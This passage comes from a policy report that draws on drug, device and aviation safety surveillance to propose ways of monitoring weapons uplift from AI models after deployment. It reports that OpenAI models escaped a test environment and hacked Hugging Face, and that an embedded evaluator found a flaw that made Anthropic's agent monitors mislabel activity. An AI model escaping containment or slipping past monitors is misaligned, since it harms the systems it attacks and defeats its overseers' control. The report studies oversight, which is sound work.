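The FDA uses a similar process with its own database. Its staff assess the signal, and the agency can then publish a safety communication, require a new warning or, in rare cases, move to withdraw approval. The strongest warning it can require is a boxed warning, which appears in a black frame at the top of the prescribing information.

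### What doctors do not report

Doctors and patients report only a small share of suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked for side effects intensively, for instance by examining hospital patients, and then checked how many of those side effects had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% were missing from the system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

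Doctors do not reliably report severe reactions either. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is highly visible, yet the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. An Australian hospital had reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so reporting rates seem to depend heavily on local practice. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had tied under-reporting closely to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

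Under-reporting does not change the PRR if it is uniform. If doctors report 6% of every kind of reaction to every medicine, the shares in the formula stay the same, and so does the ratio, but the number of reported cases falls. The 20 reports of liver injury would represent about 330 injured patients, and a medicine that had injured 40 people would probably produce only two or three reports, around the minimum of three.

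Uneven reporting distorts the ratio. Suppose doctors have read about liver injury with the new medicine and report it three times as readily as they otherwise would. Without that publicity there would have been about 7 reports instead of 20, and the PRR would have been about 3.6. Regulators therefore can't tell from the ratio alone how much of an increase is due to the medicine and how much to publicity.

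### Rofecoxib

Spontaneous reports work worst when a medicine makes an already common health problem more common. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck had designed it to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, and many people with arthritis took it daily.

In 2000, the VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen protective. The FDA's label for rofecoxib did not include the heart findings until April 2002.

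Merck's APPROVe trial settled the question of rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk, although it was designed to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. It gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after it had been on sale for more than five years and more than 80 million people had taken it.

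The difference between those two rates is 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, or one extra event for every 139 years of treatment. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen one extra heart attack or stroke in just under three years, along with one that would have happened anyway. Even a careful doctor could not have told the two apart. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug, let alone report it.

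Some researchers did find the excess by comparing large numbers of medical records. A 2005 study led by the FDA scientist David Graham used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group, and estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from one insurer's patients to the whole country, but even the lower end is very large for a drug that regulators had been monitoring all along.

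### Scheduled reports and active searches

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. It gave the FDA power to order label changes and new studies of drugs already on sale, and required it to build a system that would search medical records for signs of harm. European regulators also strengthened their rules, and regulators in both places now combine spontaneous reports with methods that do not depend on a doctor suspecting that a drug caused harm.

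Companies must submit periodic safety update reports, which summarise new evidence on a medicine's risks and benefits and estimate how many people have taken it. Under the standard EU schedule, reports are due every six months for the first two years on sale, yearly for the next two, and then every three years. The interval lengthens because each new report on a well-known medicine usually adds less than the last. Regulators can shorten the interval if they have new concerns.

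According to European Medicines Agency (2026) guidance, assessment of these reports can lead to the restriction or removal of one of the medicine's approved uses. The reports are similar to a renewal in what they cover, but the medicine stays authorised if the review runs late.

Sentinel, the search system that Congress asked for, covers the insurance claims and health records of many millions of Americans. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format, run the same program, which the FDA sends them, and return summary results. A study can compare everyone in these records who started one drug with everyone who started another, including people whose doctors never suspected a side effect.

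After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in October 2010, doctors reported many cases of serious bleeding. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older alternative, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it, whereas dabigatran was new. The pilot did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older Americans did, and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. The risk was therefore real but smaller than the reports had suggested.

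Large studies without a comparison group are much less informative. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 studies that South Korean rules required after approval. In one study, 8.5% of patients had an adverse event, and in another, 40% did. The studies covered different diseases and had no control groups, so no one can tell from these figures which medicine caused more harm.

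### Devices and registries

Medical devices can harm people through a design fault, a bad batch or a surgeon's error, and an implant may take years to fail. The EU's device rules therefore require manufacturers to report individual incidents by set deadlines and to watch for patterns. The table compares these rules with those for medicines.

| Company's duty in the EU | Medicines | Medical devices |
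|---|---|---|
| Report a serious case | Within 15 days | Within 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Report less serious cases | Within 90 days | Only if their number or severity rises significantly |
| Submit or prepare a periodic report | Every six months at first, eventually every three years | At least yearly for higher-risk classes, at least every two years for class IIa |

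Periodic reports on devices do not become less frequent as experience grows. The manufacturer sets an expected rate of non-serious incidents in advance and must file a trend report if the actual rate is significantly higher and could change the balance of benefit and risk.

For example, a manufacturer of insulin pumps might expect ten complaints a quarter about skin irritation under the adhesive. Fourteen complaints would be unremarkable, since chance would produce that many or more in about one quarter out of seven. But chance would produce 18 or more only about once in 70 quarters, so the manufacturer would have to look for a cause, such as a supplier changing the glue. The manufacturer chooses the expected rate, however, and if it had chosen 15, then 18 complaints would look normal.

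Registries avoid that problem because they record successes as well as failures. A joint registry records the model of every artificial hip or knee that participating hospitals implant, and every later operation to replace it, called a revision. Its staff can therefore calculate what share of each model has failed after one, five or ten years, and compare models. Sweden set up its hip registry in 1979 and Australia began a national one in 1999.

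#### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR hips in 2003. One version capped the patient's own thigh bone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. Both had a metal ball moving in a metal cup. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in 2005 as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, a route that did not require a clinical trial. Researchers later traced that equivalence back through dozens of earlier devices, a chain of comparisons much like the one that leads to biocreep in drug trials.

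In 2007, the Australian registry reported that surgeons were revising the ASR cap more often than expected, and it soon found the same for the ASR XL. DePuy stopped selling both in Australia in December 2009, citing commercial reasons, but went on selling the ASR XL elsewhere. It recalled both worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had revised about 12% of the caps and 13% of the ASR XL total hips within five years, compared with a few per cent of conventional hips. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips.

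A registry can detect a difference this large with very few patients. If 3% of hips normally fail within five years, one or two in a group of 50 would be expected to fail. In a group of 50 ASR hips, about six would be expected to fail, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such groups at the normal rate. A hospital that fitted five ASR hips a year would probably have had too few failures to notice a problem.

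The registry found the problem early, but the worldwide recall came about three years after the first Australian warning. For much of that time, DePuy blamed surgeons' technique, since a badly placed cup sheds more metal. Registry data could not entirely rule this out, because surgeons choose which patients get which hip. But the data could show that surgeons as a group were getting much better results with other models, and the reason for a failure makes little difference to the patient.

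### How often surveillance changes an approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32.0%) had had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years (interquartile range 2.5 to 6.0 years).

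Because the molecule does not change, most of these drugs probably carried the risk from the first day, so nearly all of the 4.2 years passed before the risk was detected only because detection was slow. A perfect five-year renewal would have caught the same risks after 5 years, so surveillance was somewhat quicker for a typical affected drug. It also kept finding risks after the point at which the EU normally stops renewing. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

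Surveillance seldom overturned an approval. Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only 3 were withdrawals. In the other 120 cases, the FDA left the approval in place and told doctors to use the drug more carefully. Under the formula for stale findings, a 30.8% chance of an event within ten years corresponds to a rate, L, of about 0.003 a month, a tenth of the rate assumed for uplift findings. The comparison is loose because a new warning does not make an approval false and the study could not count undiscovered risks.

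Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease before it has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Drugs approved this way had 2.2 times as many safety events as others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* finds that 36 of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 (69.2%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That study also counted ordinary new warnings, so its share is not comparable with the 32.0%, but both results support closer monitoring of drugs approved on thinner evidence.

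It is less clear whether the reforms after rofecoxib made surveillance faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs that the FDA approved before and after the 2007 law took effect. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2%) had a safety action by the end of 2024. Within five years of approval, 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones had a safety action, a difference that chance could explain.

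Among the drugs that had an action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but this comparison leaves out every drug whose first action came later. Once Doernberg and colleagues accounted for the characteristics of all the drugs, they found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action. They estimated that the time had shortened by 60%, with an interval running from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or with none. The data also cannot show whether fewer actions meant safer drugs or missed risks.

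### What surveillance depends on

Surveillance works well when a product has many users, its harm is visible, there is a baseline rate to compare against, someone has a duty to report, and an authority has the power to act. When one of these is missing, evidence arrives late or leads to no action.

Detecting rare harms takes many users. If a medicine injures 1 person in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has only a 26% chance of including a case. It takes about 30,000 participants to raise that chance to 95%. If doctors report 6% of cases, about a million people must take the medicine before a regulator can be 95% sure of receiving the three reports that the usual screen for safety problems requires.

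Large numbers don't help if nobody connects the harm with the product. In 1961, a few years after thalidomide's release, doctors noticed that it caused birth defects because babies with severely shortened limbs had previously been so rare. Doctors also saw heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, but heart attacks are common, so the drug's role wasn't apparent. Harm is even harder to observe when the person responsible tries to hide it, as someone using an AI model to build a weapon would.

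**A comparison rate** shows how often a harm occurs without the product, so that the product's own effect can be estimated. Suppose a drug causes one extra case of an illness per 10,000 patients a year. If the illness normally strikes 1 person in 100,000, the drug makes it eleven times as common, and a screen should find it easily. If the illness normally strikes 1 in 100, the total rises from 100 cases to 101 per 10,000 patients, and no practical screen would find the difference. Registries and Sentinel can detect smaller effects than spontaneous reports can, because they also count the people who were not harmed.

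A duty to report is no use if the reports contain little new information. From 2018, the EU ran a pilot in which companies had to search EudraVigilance for signals in selected medicines and notify regulators of each one they validated. In July 2025, the European Commission dropped the requirement for separate notifications and the pilot ended. Companies must still monitor the safety of their medicines and report urgent issues. The GVP guideline warns against flooding the urgent channel with less important information. Reporting by doctors is the weaker point, because it supplies much of the evidence but the rules on companies do nothing to make busy doctors report.

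Evidence of harm protects patients only if someone acts on it. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standardised corrective action. Before the 2007 law, the FDA had to negotiate the wording of warnings with the manufacturer, which is partly why rofecoxib's label took so long to change. Merck itself decided to withdraw rofecoxib, and DePuy itself decided to recall the ASR hip. Pharmacies could return unsold rofecoxib, and patients could stop taking it the same day. The ASR recall stopped surgeons from implanting more of the hips, but patients who already had one needed regular checks, and thousands needed another operation to remove it.

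## What surveillance could reveal about AI weapons uplift

Researchers identified the dangers of rofecoxib and the ASR hip because the products harmed thousands of patients, who could be compared with patients who had used something else. To monitor Model M the same way, an authority would have to count the people who used it and went on to build a weapon or break into a network, and compare them with attackers who had not used it. For biological and chemical weapons, there is almost nobody to count. Cyberattacks are common and victims often notice them, but investigators seldom learn which tools an intruder used, let alone how much each one helped.

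### Why a quiet year proves little

M may have millions of users, but only the few who attempt an attack matter here. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If the authority has seen no success, the highest p it cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

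(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 attempts without a success, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%. This bound holds only if the authority would have heard of any success. If it hears of only a share r of successes, the bound after n attempts rises to 3/(r n). With r = 6%, the median reporting rate for drug side effects, the true success rate could be as high as 5% after 1,000 attempts with no reported success.

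The right value of r depends on what counts as a success. An attack that killed people would almost certainly be discovered, although the attacker's use of M might not be. Someone who grew a dangerous virus and stored it would tell nobody, and State A's laboratory trial measured something closer to this second case.

Even full reporting would not be enough to check the month 0 finding. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds with the internet alone, then 1.3 in 1,000 succeed with M at its original uplift of 1.3, and 2 in 1,000 succeed if its uplift has risen to the treaty's limit of 2. With 100 attempts a year, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 88% in the first case and 82% in the second. Under the illustrative failure rate of 3% a month, State B would put the chance that a year-old finding is false at 30%. A year without a successful attack would lower that only to about 28.5%.

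State B would not know the number of attempts either. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a reporting system for AI incidents and acknowledge that reports alone cannot show how large a risk is. A regulator also needs to know how many people use a model and how often they make each kind of request.

### How much of an attack was the model's doing

Suppose the police arrest a man who has made a weapon and find months of conversations with model M on his laptop. If M multiplies the chance of success by u, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then the share of successful users who needed M is 1 − 1/u. That share is 23% at an uplift of 1.3 and 50% at an uplift of 2, the treaty's limit. So even if M were exactly at the limit, there would be an even chance that the man could have succeeded without it.

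More cases would help, but an authority would need a worrying number of them. If half of all attackers use M, then M's users make up 57% of successful attackers at an uplift of 1.3, and 67% at an uplift of 2. The authority would need records of about 140 successful attacks to have an 80% chance of telling these uplifts apart, if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Drug investigators can test whether a medicine caused a side effect by stopping and restarting it. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, suggest an equivalent for AI systems in healthcare. Investigators would reproduce an error under the original conditions, then remove or replace one part of the system at a time to find the cause.

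Investigators could replay the arrested man's questions to the same version of M and check how good the answers were. They could also have someone look for the same answers online. But they could not have the man repeat his work without M, because he would still know what he learned from it. The replay would show what help he received, but only a new trial with other people would show how much difference that help made.

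### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the reporting threshold is high. The law covers deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or harm involving chemical or biological weapons.

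In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to work out how to extend reporting to incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Length News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*).

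New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Companies that sign the EU Code must send the AI Office a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The shortest deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties have produced little public evidence so far. California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. Outsiders learned about the AI break-ins of 2026 mainly from the companies involved, press reports and an outside investigation that OpenAI agreed to host. Ziosi treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and concludes that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

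A change in M's uplift would not count as an incident under SB 53, even with the planned extension, because a laboratory could discover that M more than doubled novices' success rate without anyone having died or lost control of the model. The EU Code would require only an updated report, with no fixed deadline.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Gailmard and colleagues argue that pre-release tests cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, and that companies know far more about its failures than regulators do. Reports triggered by actual events also leave companies less discretion than periodic self-assessments. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short version of the argument, adds that governments can build a reporting system gradually, without a large new agency.

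After reviewing 21 studies of American reporting systems, Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with two reporting channels. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events. Anyone, including customers and companies that build on the model, could voluntarily report less serious problems. People who reported promptly and honestly would get some legal protection. The precedent is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties such as licence suspension.

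The list has to be short because vague duties produce too many reports. Suppose M has 10 million users, of whom 100 want help with a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 10,090 people, 10,000 of them innocent. If the developer had to report every flag, the agency would spend nearly all its time reviewing innocent users, such as students and novelists, and would hold private conversations it had no reason to see.

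But a short list of severe events leaves out most evidence about uplift, which consists of test scores, blocked requests and failed attempts. One solution would be to make some test results reportable. M's developer might have 15 days to tell State A about any test, its own or someone else's, that put M's upper estimate above 2 or its screening score above the agreed margin. Such results would be few and easy to recognise, and they could appear long before anyone built a weapon. However, the rule would also give the developer a reason to avoid tests that might produce reportable results, so State A would need other sources.

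Balendran and colleagues focus more on what a report contains. They want each one to record the exact version of the AI system, the sequence of events and any other system involved, in a vocabulary that every institution shares. Drug regulators have such a vocabulary for side effects. Without one, an authority could not add up reports from two developers if one called an event a "jailbreak" (a way past a model's safeguards) and the other called it a "policy violation". Other parts of the proposal do not carry over to weapons uplift, because it relies on patients, doctors and hospital staff to notice errors and want them fixed. A person who gets useful weapons advice from M has no reason to report it.

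### Signals that come before an attack

An authority can also look for evidence that M's uplift has changed without waiting for anyone to succeed.

| Signal | What it can detect | Who holds the data | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts seen by the provider | Who seeks help, and with what | The provider | Days to months, longer for the public | Disguised requests; open-weight models run privately |
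| Repeated tests of a released model | Higher scores with current tools | The tester and the developer | About half the interval between tests | Methods the testers don't try |
| New elicitation results | Methods that get more out of existing models | Researchers, and attackers | Until someone publishes | Methods that attackers keep secret |
| Bounties | Ways past the safeguards | The company that pays | Days to weeks after discovery | Uplift itself |
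| Reports from staff and outside researchers | Results that a company ignored or withheld | The person who reports | Unpredictable | Fear of reprisal |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Weak tests and overlooked warnings | The evaluators, under an agreement | Days, if they are always present | Companies that refuse; use of open-weight models after release |

#### Misuse attempts

A company that runs its model on its own servers can check what users ask. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Five cases involved research that could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

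In one case, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic suspected that the aim was to make the virus more harmful. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Similar research can lead to a vaccine, so even someone who read the full conversation might not be able to tell which aim the scientist had.

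These cases could give an authority grounds to reopen a finding, even though they do not measure uplift. State A tested M on novices, and a result for novices does not cover experienced virologists. Anthropic now treats the two groups differently. *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, an article in the partisan Western Journal, quotes the company's judgment that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic wrote that for its current models "we cannot make that same assurance".

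The number of cases is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because it depends on how hard the company looks. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned over a year, including only those with enough detail to study. The Western Journal also quotes results from a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If a similar search found 70 next year, the increase could reflect more misuse or a better search.

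Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That may be because those models have stronger safeguards, fewer people have tried to misuse them, or Anthropic missed the attempts. The article dates the report to 10 September, so the public learned of the earliest cases about nine months after Anthropic dealt with them.

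If M were an open-weight model, its developer would see none of this, because users would run their own copies.

#### Repeated tests and new methods

A re-test is far more informative than a year without attacks. Suppose a test catches 80% of models that have gone over the limit and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If M passes, the chance that its finding is false drops from 30% to about 8%. Even a trial as weak as the one in Boston, with about a 36% chance of catching a model over the limit, would lower it to about 22%.

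Open-weight models are the easiest for a rival state to re-test, although they are the hardest to monitor in use. State B could download M and try its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning without asking State A for anything. For a model on private servers, State B would depend on the developer for access.

An authority can use published elicitation results to decide when to re-test a model early. If State A had cleared GPT-4 Turbo after its first cyber test, Project Naptime's results would have been a reason to reopen the finding at once. State A could keep a list of models similar to M and re-test M whenever a new method raised the score of any of them by more than the agreed margin.

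Attackers won't publish their methods, and researchers may be reluctant to publish one that gets a model to help with weapons. For this problem, Gailmard and colleagues recommend a procedure from software security, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the maker has fixed it. This works less well for an open-weight model, because its developer can't fix the copies people already have.

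#### Bounties and reports from insiders

Under a bounty scheme, a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses. In its risk report, Anthropic lists a bug bounty among its measures against chemical and biological weapons, alongside monitoring and threat intelligence. Such schemes usually reward people for finding ways past a model's safeguards. Those discoveries would not affect M's finding, because State A tested M with its safeguards off. A bounty for better ways to elicit a model's capabilities would be more useful, although the company would have to set harmless substitute tasks to avoid paying people to plan attacks.

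Unclaimed prizes are weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that an absence of attacks is. If 50 teams try to get past a model's safeguards and all fail, up to about 6% of equally skilled attackers could still succeed.

Employees may know about results that never reached a model report. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who saw an alarming test result might have no protection. Outside researchers can submit cases to the AI Incident Database, a voluntary public collection, but Gailmard and colleagues note that it offers submitters no formal legal protection.

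### Evaluators inside the developer

State B cannot learn from a published finding how hard the testers pushed M, which runs they discarded or whether a colleague objected. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators in developers' offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The proposal concerns risks from companies' own use of AI, such as agents that evade monitoring, but embedded evaluators could also check uplift findings. They could read the elicitation logs and notice, for instance, that M's testers had stopped every cyber task at 10 million tokens.

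The idea has been tried twice. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways to defeat its monitoring of internal AI agents. The employee found several unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel agents' activity, so the monitors would probably have missed it. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

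Over the summer, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but stayed for six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Visits on fixed dates leave gaps and give a company time to prepare. If the company chooses the dates, it may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Some other industries already have permanent on-site oversight, and the American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting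 embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has promised them ongoing access.

The most obvious objection is confidentiality, because evaluators would overhear trade secrets and might later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators may join a rival, like the one-year limit on some senior American bank examiners. Details of uplift tests could also help someone build a weapon, so the quarterly reports would have to leave out some of the evidence that a sceptical reader would most want.

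Companies also worry about creating evidence against themselves. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, companies that accept them take on legal risks that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues reply that such exposure is largely the point of an independent check, and that agreed rules on redaction and a right of reply can limit the damage.

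They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. Under a treaty, such a clause would defeat much of the purpose, because State B could not tell a withdrawn assessment from one that never started. Permanent evaluators may also grow close to the staff they are supposed to check. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

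### When a state would have to report itself

Under a treaty, State B would get most of these signals only through State A, which would be as reluctant to report a problem with M as to withdraw M's clearance. A drug company has similar reasons to hide problems, but doctors and patients can report them without its permission, and a regulator can punish it for concealment.

State A's silence should reassure State B only to the extent that State A would report a serious signal. Suppose State B thinks there is a 40% chance that a serious signal about M will arise in a given year, and a 50% chance that State A would report it. After a year of silence, State B should still put the chance that there was a signal at 25%. If it thinks State A would never report one, the chance stays at 40%.

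State B could look for evidence that does not come through State A, such as published elicitation results. It might also test M as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards would then be on, and the developer might not sell to State B. Anthropic, for example, bars users in China, Russia and Iran, according to the Free Press Journal.

International inspectors are another possibility, but states can keep considerable control over inspections, as they do with nuclear ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that the inspected state must consent to each inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the agency's safeguards rules, inspectors keep to agreed points within declared sites, and the state may send its own representatives with them.

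Companies' misuse reports are also likely to cover some states more than others. The September report described six attempts to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* places three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. This distribution may simply reflect who broke Anthropic's rules. But if State B's diplomats relied on such reports, they would be trusting a company in State A to expose its own government as readily as a foreign one.

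A treaty could borrow from the pilots' reporting system by rewarding states that report their own problems. If State A reported a problem with M and corrected it within a set time, the parties would treat State A as having complied, but they would count the problem as a violation if State B discovered it first. State A would then have a reason to report early if it thought State B might find the problem. But a state could also release models carelessly and report each problem just before anyone else noticed, so the treaty would have to limit how often a state could use the rule.

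## Standing certificates corrected by order: airworthiness directives

If State A finds out that M has crossed the treaty's limit, it has to correct the problem wherever people use M, possibly long before the next renewal date. Aviation authorities handle a similar problem with airworthiness directives. They approve an aircraft design once, with no end date, and if they later discover a dangerous fault, they issue a directive ordering every owner to fix it.

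### Why a type certificate has no end date

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. The American rule, reprinted in training material from the aircraft repair trade association ARSA (2026), keeps a certificate in effect until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. The British rule, the CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*, grants certificates for an "unlimited duration" as long as the holder keeps complying with the rules for manufacturers.

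Authorities very rarely take a certificate away. In the best-known case, the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate for about five weeks in 1979, after an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago and 273 people died.

A design doesn't wear out as an aircraft does, and each flight adds evidence about it, as each patient does about a medicine. If certificates lapsed, a late renewal would ground every aircraft of the type, including those nobody had reason to doubt. The FAA also doesn't need to wait for a renewal date. According to a notice from GPO, the US government's publishing office, the agency may reinspect any civil aircraft, engine or propeller at any time.

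Certifiers nevertheless accept assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *21.A.1 Scope*, a collection of rules and guidance, lists several, such as predictions of how often parts will fail and the expectation that crews have the skill to follow the procedures. If experience shows that an assumption was false, the authority has to order a correction.

### From a failure to an order

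The system depends on manufacturers reporting failures. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a manufacturer must report listed types of failure within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. The list includes engine failures and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. European manufacturers have 72 hours, and within 30 days they should tell the authority whether they have confirmed an unsafe condition and what they intend to do.

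The European deadline starts only when the manufacturer identifies a possible unsafe condition. It does not start if the manufacturer has received several reports of a broken part but sincerely believes the break is harmless.

Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, American regulators issue a directive when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. A mechanic's mistake on one aircraft fails the second part of this test, but a confusing instruction that leads many mechanics to make the same mistake could pass it. EASA uses nearly the same test, and its guidance adds that a design can be unsafe even if it meets every certification requirement.

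A European airworthiness directive must state the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required actions, the time allowed for them and the date the directive takes effect. The manufacturer must propose the correction and give owners instructions for carrying it out. In the United States, anyone who operates an aircraft that does not comply with a directive breaks the law with each flight.

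Owners can propose a different fix (an alternative method of compliance) if it provides an acceptable level of safety. EASA's *Who can approve an extension of the compliance time for an AD?* explains that an owner who wants a longer deadline must offer something that makes up for the extra risk, although national authorities can grant short exemptions for urgent operational reasons.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments before issuing it. In an emergency, it issues the directive immediately and asks for comments when it later publishes the directive as a final rule, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

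#### How long an owner may wait

EASA has a method for setting deadlines. Its target for large aircraft is at most one catastrophe from technical causes per 10 million flying hours. Over a 60,000-hour life, that gives each aircraft a 0.6% chance of a catastrophe. EASA reserves a quarter of this, 0.15%, for periods when an aircraft flies with a known fault that its owner has not yet fixed. It assumes ten such periods, so each one may use up 0.015%. If the fault causes catastrophes at a rate of r per hour, the average time allowed for the repair is:

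t = 0.00015 / r

| Catastrophes per flying hour due to the fault | Average time to correct it |
|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 hours, or 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours, or 6 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 hours, or 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 150 hours, or 3 weeks |
| More than 2 in a million | None: ground the aircraft |

Without the last row, an aircraft could make a few extremely dangerous flights because their total risk would be small. For large fleets, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the fleet during the repair period should also not exceed 10%. For 6,000 aircraft, this cuts the time allowed to about a ninth of the figure in the table. EASA calls the results theoretical maximums and expects faster repairs wherever they would not be very costly or disruptive.

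### A yearly check on each aircraft

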